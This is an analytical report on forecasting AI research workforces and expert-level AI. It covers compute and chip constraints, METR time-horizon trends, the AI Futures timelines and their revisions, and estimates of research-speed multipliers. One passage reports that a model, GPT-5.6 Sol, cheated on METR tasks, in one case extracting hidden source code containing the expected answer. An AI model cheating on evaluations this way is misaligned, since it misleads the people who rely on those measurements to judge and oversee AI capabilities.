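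Small differences in the yearly rates quickly become large differences in the result. The two-year total is about 250 million at the low end of the interval for efficiency and about 5 billion at the high end. Epoch AI's interval for the starting number is even wider, spanning a factor of 750, but the uncertainty about efficiency alone would match it after four and a half years.

The billion workers in the top row would have only GPT-5's abilities. In practice, developers use much of their progress to build more capable models. If each new worker takes as much computation as a GPT-5 worker did, as in the row for better models, the number of workers grows only with hardware. After two years the company has 112 million workers instead of a billion, all of them better than the original 7 million. Which workforce is worth more depends on whether greater numbers can make up for lower ability in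 the work at hand.

Even 112 million may be too many, because the most capable models have been getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. If a company triples its spending each year and the cost of a frontier worker also triples, the number of frontier workers it can run stays the same. If the cost rises 18-fold, the number it can run falls by five-sixths each year, from 7 million to about 190,000 after two years.

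Li's memory-based estimate gives a rough check on the table's figure of 112 million. Adjusted for working hours, it implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could run the equivalent of about 29 million to 214 million full-time employees on frontier models, using chips shipped through 2027. OpenAI had about half of the three companies' computing power at the end of 2025, so its share would be roughly 15 million to 107 million. That range assumes OpenAI used all its chips to run agents, while the table's figure assumes it used 44%. The two calculations define a worker differently, but the comparison suggests that a frontier worker of 2027 will need more hardware than a GPT-5 worker did.

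### Limits on chips and power

Dean expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects a chip to its memory, to limit chip production through 2027. He expected manufacturers to roughly double their capacity for both each year, but newer designs are harder to make, so he lowered his estimate of output growth to 1.65-fold.

Dean expected chip production to grow more slowly after that. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, so their production could grow for several years by taking over capacity that TSMC had built for other products. By 2027, AI chips could be using about 40% of those lines. From then on, growth would depend increasingly on new factories, and Dean expected chip production to grow only about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at 1.35-fold a year, the computing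 power produced would grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.25-fold before.

Electricity could slow growth too. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data center capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power supply will grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from threefold. If chips keep doing about a third more computation per watt each year, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year, close to Dean's 3.4. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so a company short of power can't quickly add more.

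### When the leaders run out of other people's chips

A leading company's computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply only while the company can take a larger share from other users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their combined share starts at 20%, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows threefold. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock. If several other developers are growing as quickly, they reach that limit sooner.

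Dean's forecast would run into the same limit. He expects the leading company to use 20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027. If that share kept growing 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 100% in about four years. Once the share stopped growing, the company's annual compute growth would fall from 3.4-fold to 2.25-fold, even if chip factories kept to their earlier pace.

The world could in principle compensate by producing chips faster, but the cost would be enormous. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought with each dollar spent on AI chips rises by 49% a year. At that rate, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to keep computing power growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of today's world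 economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically.

Revenue could pay for some of it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But the large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the buildout, and that spending has been growing about 1.7-fold a year, well short of 2.7-fold.

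The workforce would keep growing even if spending slowed. If a company started with one year's purchases of computing power and bought the same amount every year, its stock would double in the first year, then grow by a half, then by a third. The formula's constant *h* would become a factor that shrinks each year, and five- or ten-year projections that ignored this would be much too high.

### More tokens for each task

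Whether a forecaster needs to adjust for rising token use depends on how they measured efficiency. The threefold figure already includes it for benchmark questions, because Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. A forecaster who starts from the price of a token has to divide the efficiency gain by the growth in tokens used per task. If tokens become six times cheaper to produce each year but a model uses three times as many for the same task, the company can run only twice as many workers on the same chips.

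Benchmark questions also stay the same length from year to year, while the jobs people give agents are getting longer. An agent with more context uses more memory, so a worker could become more expensive to run as its assignments grow, even if its skill stays the same.

Customers also compete for the same chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, and that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. A developer that can sell every token it produces gives up revenue whenever it uses a chip for its own research agents. It may decide that faster research is worth the lost revenue, but a projection that holds the share of chips used for research constant assumes the developer will keep making that choice as the rental price rises.

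## How trends in capability are used to date expert-level AI

Growth in hardware and efficiency can increase the number of AI workers from 7 million to a billion without making any of them more capable. To forecast a data center full of experts, a forecaster also needs to estimate when a single copy will reach expert level. That date also affects how many experts there are at first. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, and running an expert takes the same amount of computation whenever it arrives, then the company can initially run 16 times as many experts if they arrive two years later.

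The best-known trend for estimating when AI will reach expert level is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

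- METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
- It runs each AI model six times on every task.
- It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has two parameters. For a task that takes a person time *t*:

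chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two points make *b* about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

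A horizon measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person, though people often mistake it for the length of time a model can work by itself. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The two hours is the time needed by someone new to the project, like a contractor, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less.

### From a working week to a working year

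When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR later enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times under both sets:

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
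| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The newest estimates come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, it would take about two doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours and 5.6 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

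| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | December 2027 | November 2029 |
| 131 days | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The original paper's long-run trend reached month-long tasks in 2030. Time horizons have grown faster than that trend since the paper appeared, so even the slowest projection in the table now reaches month-long tasks two years earlier.

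If the true horizon in November was 20 hours, every date in the table moves back by one doubling time. A much bigger problem is that the table can't be used to date expert-level AI until a forecaster decides what horizon an expert has.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the *AI 2027* forecasters, is the most detailed attempt to answer this. It measures progress against effective compute instead of the calendar, because a trend line drawn against dates can't represent changes in the pace of research. Horizons grew steadily while developers were rapidly adding computing power and staff. Horizons should grow more slowly if developers add these more slowly, and faster if AI starts to speed up research.

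In its first stage, the model dates the automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The forecasters:

- estimate how the horizon rises with effective compute;
- guess what horizon an automated coder would need, which gives the effective compute it requires;
- simulate the growth of a leading company's hardware, staff and AI assistance until it has that much;
- repeat the simulation with many different parameter values to get a range of dates.

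The second stage runs from there to the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. How long this stage takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model projects progress toward superintelligence.

Headcount forecasts usually refer to something like the model's "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures warns that its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough. The model's dates for automated coding are therefore better supported than its dates for a general expert.

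### Curves that reach infinity

An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so AI Futures argues that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

If the next doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in three years. The doublings take 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on, and this infinite series adds up to 36 months.

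The three-year figure doesn't depend on the starting horizon. On this curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon reaches year-long tasks in 16 months, and a model with a one-second horizon reaches them in 33 months. If doublings took a constant 3.6 months, the first model would take 20 months and the second almost seven years.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this objection to *AI 2027* in a June 2025 critique. The scenario's superexponential curves led to superhuman coders within a few years almost regardless of what AI could do at the start, and they fitted the past data poorly. The forecasters have since conceded other errors in that model, but they still defend the upward curve, arguing that horizons must eventually become infinite.

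That argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the curve has to bend at some point, not when or how sharply. METR compared several shapes in 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity in finite time. The forecasters therefore have to guess how sharp the bend is. Thomas Kwa, one of the main developers of the horizon method, pointed out in a note for METR (2026) that changing this parameter can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

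Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replaced the superexponential trend with an exponential one, keeping his own settings otherwise, and the forecast arrival of the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030.

The required horizon is almost as uncertain. Kokotajlo asks whether a horizon of one month, at 80% reliability, would be enough or whether an automated coder would need 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling or five and a half years at 196 days. A single task could be 100 years long because a large software project can easily take a team 100 person-years.

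A colleague of Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project also attributes to him an argument for a low horizon requirement, while admitting to not fully understanding it. The argument is that AI might only need a horizon long enough to begin improving itself quickly, because its horizon would then grow fast enough to stay ahead of whatever tasks came next.

### How the dates have moved

With median settings, the *AI 2027* model of April 2025 predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. Eli Lifland, the forecast's lead author, distrusted the model enough to keep his own median at 2030.

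The December 2025 model moved the superexponential result from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures breaks down the five years as follows:

- About two years came from smaller benefits of AI assistance before coding is fully automated.
- About one came from new parameter values, mostly for horizons.
- About one came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one came from including the computing power that experiments need.

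Much of the first item corrected the old model, which had implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so AI that doubled research effort would double the rate of progress forever. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. The forecasters say these modeling changes affected their views more than any new evidence did.

Since then their dates have moved almost entirely in the other direction.

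| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's April figure is from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's is from *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The table understates the change because the researcher milestone in the last two rows is harder to reach than the coder milestone in the first two. The ranges around the medians are also very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

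In August, the AI Futures Project stopped relying on horizons alone. Its authors wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", including that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

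Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The result is 21 months, or about May 2028.

Uplift has a more natural endpoint than the horizon does, but its current value is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. An earlier METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A starting value of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months.

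A third method extrapolated a developer's revenue, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people guessed many of the inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his settings.

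The November revision followed METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which means it was speeding up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down.

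This is a lot to conclude from one company's results. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration would put AI's contribution at between 1.2 and 2.6 times. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave accelerations as low as 1.1. The forecasters also thought in August that the speedup from AI was among the measures furthest behind their scenario.

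### Why extrapolate at all

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without knowing why AI improves, which is an advantage when theories about the causes keep failing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and he thought horizons might reach eight hours by August. He later reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that progress had been somewhat faster than usual but without any very large jumps. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, which was closer to what extending the earlier trend would have predicted than to eight hours.

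Even quite large measurement errors also have little effect on the trend. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so whether GPT-2 had a horizon of half a second or three seconds hardly changes the slope. If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time the same.

AI Futures thinks that quantitative extrapolation has, on balance, a better record than intuition. Its main examples are forecasts based on trends in computing power. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, both predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s. Hans Moravec used the same approach in 1988 and predicted 2010, so the date depends on the level at which a forecaster stops extrapolating as well as on the trend.

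Some forecasters limit how far they extrapolate by assuming that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Horizon data go back to 2019, so this rule would extend the trend to roughly 2034. AI Futures calls it a rule of thumb and runs its simulations well beyond 2034, but acknowledges that they become less reliable the further they go.

### What the horizon curve leaves out

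METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with automatic scoring. Developers can train models on this kind of work because a computer can check the answers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a laboratory could raise its models' horizons by collecting more cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, even without intending to influence METR's results. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

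Other kinds of work have much shorter horizons than software. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. If those horizons also double every 3.6 months, they are 19 to 24 months behind. An AI expert that needed both skills would arrive only when computer use caught up, so a forecast of general experts based on a software trend could be too early.

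The need for reliability causes a similar delay. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of hours or days. Employers who can easily discard bad attempts would care about the 50% horizon, while others would care about the 90% horizon.

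Passing a test may not be enough either. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular benchmark. Kwa adds that when models need help half as often, people don't necessarily spend half as long helping, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

The data are thinnest for the longest tasks, where the extrapolation begins. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. It labels measurements above 16 hours made with that set as unreliable. The November report uses longer tasks, but timing people costs more as tasks get longer. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether the trend was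 accelerating.

Models can also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every horizon is ten times too long, the date for any given horizon is later by the time it takes for 3.3 doublings, which is a year at the present pace. An error of that size is tolerable in a forecast for the 2030s but too large in a forecast for next year.

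### The record so far

The superexponential curve in *AI 2027* did badly at first. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo pointed out that the curve predicted an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%.

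By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, underestimated progress. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. In early March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By November, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, at her 80th percentile.

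Still, her mistake was small when expressed as a date. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, five hours in November 2025 would have become 40 hours in July 2027. The actual figure reached 40 hours about seven or eight months earlier. An error of that size would be a good result for a forecast of something several years away.

The information she needed was arguably available. METR's original report noted that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this, so it was speculative at the time. The faster rate turned out to be right, but forecasters who routinely trusted the latest six points would also often mistake noise for a trend.

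So the scenario with the sharply rising curve was too fast, at least until August, while Cotra's forecast, which stayed close to the long-run trend, was too slow.

Both tests cover less than two years, which is too short to show whether growth in horizons is accelerating or has only moved to a faster steady rate. The results are evidence against the trend flattening soon, but they provide less support for any particular date for expert-level AI.

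### When a trend breaks

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

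An extrapolation from the first three years would have been badly wrong about the fourth, because the new trend line falls as far in one year as the old one would have in seven.

Part of the break may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact. OpenAI's text sample is small, and the company has changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the score. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

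A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model from around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the old slope was unusually shallow and the new one is unusually steep. Across both segments, the fall has averaged between 0.04 and 0.05 a year since 2022, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If gw is right, forecasters should expect a rate closer to that average once OpenAI has caught up.

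The break matters less for dating expert-level AI than its size suggests, because loss and capability have often changed independently. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, yet horizons grew enormously in those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which loss leaves out by design (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

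The reverse may now be happening. Loss has been falling seven times faster since February, but METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than the roughly three months it measured for models released in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates use different tasks, which could hide a modest acceleration but would be unlikely to hide a sevenfold one.

Breaks like this make it less reliable to project one growth rate over a decade. They matter less for extrapolating over a year or two, and the horizon trend has stayed exponential even though its rate changed. They also don't show that future surprises will be in the direction of faster progress. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the faster horizon growth since 2024 probably came from developers expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. They can't keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of their training computation,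 so he expected growth to fall back toward the older rate.

Epoch AI found some support for this explanation when it tested several curve shapes on four measures of capability. Three accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows models only five code submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test.

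The 2027 dates are open to the same question, because they depend on AI having caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

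If AI assistance caused the break, Anthropic's progress should keep accelerating as its models become better assistants. If the cause was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, progress should continue at about the new rate or slow down. So far, nostalgebraist finds that the line since the break looks roughly straight, although a year of noisy data can't rule out a gentle upward curve.

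## Why more and faster workers do not speed progress in proportion

By March 2027 in the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company has an AI workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. This is as much labor as 1.5 million such coders would supply at normal speed. Yet the company's AI research advances only 4 times as fast as it would with humans alone, a ratio called the progress multiplier.

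In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) measure the multiplier against researchers who can't use any AI from after 2024, and count only algorithmic progress. They estimate that growth in training compute accounts for about half of current AI progress, and a larger workforce wouldn't speed up that half. A multiplier of 4 would therefore make overall AI progress about 2.5 times as fast.

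The multiplier rises much higher later in 2027. The table compares its quarterly averages in AI 2027's compute forecast with the output of the company's research agents and the hardware the company uses for experiments.

| 2027 | Research agents' output (tokens per second) | Experiment compute (H100-equivalents) | Stage reached | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 69 million | 1.0 million | Superhuman coder | 4 |
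| Second quarter | 116 million | 1.9 million | Superhuman coder | 10 |
| Third quarter | 180 million | 3.4 million | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| Fourth quarter | 258 million | 5.3 million | Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 |

From the first quarter to the last, the agents' total output grows less than fourfold and experiment compute about fivefold, while the multiplier grows 500-fold. Most of the multiplier's growth must come from the workers getting better, because the increases in copies and speed are far too small to explain it.

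### How a hundredfold speedup in coding becomes fivefold

*Takeoff Forecast* estimates the multiplier at the moment the company reaches each milestone. It gives 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a "superintelligent AI researcher" far better than any human one, and 2,000 for an AI far better than people at every cognitive task. The quarterly averages differ because the company keeps improving between milestones.

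Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster, taking into account the agents' numbers and skill as well as their 30-fold speed. But researchers also wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of a project's time and nothing else changed, making it 100 times faster would only roughly double the project's speed.

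They arrive at more than double because cheap coding would also let the company get more out of its chips:

- It could concentrate on its best project, for a gain of 1.5 to 3 times. If a company today gave all its chips to a team that normally has a fifth of them, the team might go 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often have little to do while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, it could go about five times as fast.
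- It could redesign projects around smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- It could waste less computation (1.2 to 2 times). Agents would look for bugs before each run, watch it overnight and stop it once the outcome was clear.
- It could run more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- It would lose something because all the agents share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

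Multiplied together, these give 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5. They call the result a guess, and it may be too high. When they extended the same list to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, which they rejected as implausible. Multiplying many separate guesses may exaggerate the coder's effect too. The estimate could also be too low, because the list leaves out some uses of abundant coding labor, such as building better training environments.

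For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. They imagined that everyone at the company works 30 times faster, which leaves each person with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to progress at 60% of the usual rate with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more compute, and then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives about 7 times the usual rate of progress.

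They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and by roughly a half for the loss of diversity. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters a lot. If the respondents' 60% were right, cutting compute to a thirtieth would slow progress to about 47% of its original rate, and the 30-fold speedup would multiply progress by 14 instead of 7.

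Kokotajlo and Lifland also used interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*. The interviewer asked researchers to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, with enough extra hardware to run them. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave answers from 1.5 to 20 times the present pace, averaging about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average, because the question was about all AI progress and not only algorithms, then applied the same factor of 2.5 for talent to get 24.

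The two results agree closely, but both use the factor of 2.5 and rely on a handful of people. The interviewees also gave inconsistent answers. Their estimates of the separate benefits of such a workforce multiplied to about 14, almost three times their direct estimate.

### Better choices of experiment

The larger multipliers come from better research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times if everyone matched the best researcher only in taste.

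The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such steps beyond the best human. Each step is a factor of 3.25, so two steps raise the multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. Full superintelligence would add another factor of eight, though this figure is a guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use research taste to answer critics who cite Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. The critics argue that if collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research can go at most ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI with excellent taste could more than double the rate of progress, even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and went no faster, because it would learn more from each experiment.

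This reply is a good reason to expect faster progress from better workers, but it gives much less support to a forecast that only adds copies or speed. A faster researcher with ordinary research taste would still have to wait for a long series of experiments.

Greenblatt found something like this when he gave AI agents a hard AI research problem in early 2026. According to Redwood Research, the agents spent most of their time on small adjustments, waited for large numbers of runs to finish, and made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. He argued that getting more out of expensive experiments than top experts do amounts to having better research taste than they have, and he thought this was at least several years away at the rate of improvement he saw then. That estimate may have been too pessimistic, since by August the AI Futures Project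 was citing preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste with checkable answers.

### One fast copy or a hundred slow ones

Economists often describe the diminishing value of extra researchers with a parallelization exponent:

useful effort = (number of workers)^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the workers doubles the useful effort. At 0.7 it adds 62%, and at 0.3 it adds 23%. Extra workers sometimes repeat what others are doing, and they all spend time explaining their results to one another. Some tasks also can't start until someone finishes the one before.

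Making each worker faster avoids most of these losses. Compare 100 copies at human speed with one copy at 100 times human speed, on a project that takes 1,000 hours of thought. Suppose 200 of those hours form a chain in which every step depends on the last:

- The fast copy does all the work itself in 10 hours.
- Among the slow copies, one works through the chain while the other 99 do everything else in about 8 hours. The project still takes 200 hours, because nobody can start a later step early.

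A hundred copies of an AI worker could match one copy running 100 times faster only if no step depended on an earlier one and the copies never needed to communicate. This is because 100 workers can't divide up steps that must be done in order, though the fast copy can always do 100 workers' jobs one after another. The 100 workers also form 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues who may need to keep each other informed, while the fast copy has to keep track of only its own notes.

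Waiting for experiments reduces the advantage of thinking faster. Suppose a chain of steps requires 200 hours of thinking from slow copies of a model, but only 10 hours from a copy that thinks 20 times as fast. If the chain also includes 50 hours of experiments, the fast copy takes 60 hours and the slow ones take 250, so the fast copy finishes only about four times as quickly. A group can also beat a single fast thinker if its members think differently, since one of them might have an idea that the fast copy would never reach. A hundred copies of the same model provide much less of this benefit than a hundred people would.

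The estimates in *Takeoff Forecast* give the same ranking. A 30-fold increase in speed is worth a factor of 7, and 30 times as many workers a factor of 3. Written as exponents, these are about 0.57 for speed and 0.32 for numbers. Speed falls short of 1 in their calculation only because the faster researchers have to share the same chips for experiments. (Fast copies also cost more hardware per token.)

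### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by first imagining a company with *worse* labor than today's. They compare three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
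| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp represents a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's AI workers are 50 times faster than people, so they experience one calendar year as 50 years. The company still has 10 million chips, but in each of those subjective years the chips do only as much computation as 200,000 would in a normal year. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so the AI workers don't have to think 50 times as fast from moment to moment.

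Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, moving from SlowCorp's labor to NormalCorp's makes research at least ten times as productive with the same total computation. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement, so it should also multiply productivity by at least ten. Their best guess is about 20.

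They chose the staff numbers to make the two moves comparable. Each move increases the time available about 50-fold. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, because they assume that extra workers help less in bigger companies. With an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller companies, five times the workers give 5^0.7 = 3.1 times the effort. With an exponent of 0.3 for the larger ones, 50 times the workers give 50^0.3 = 3.2 times the effort.

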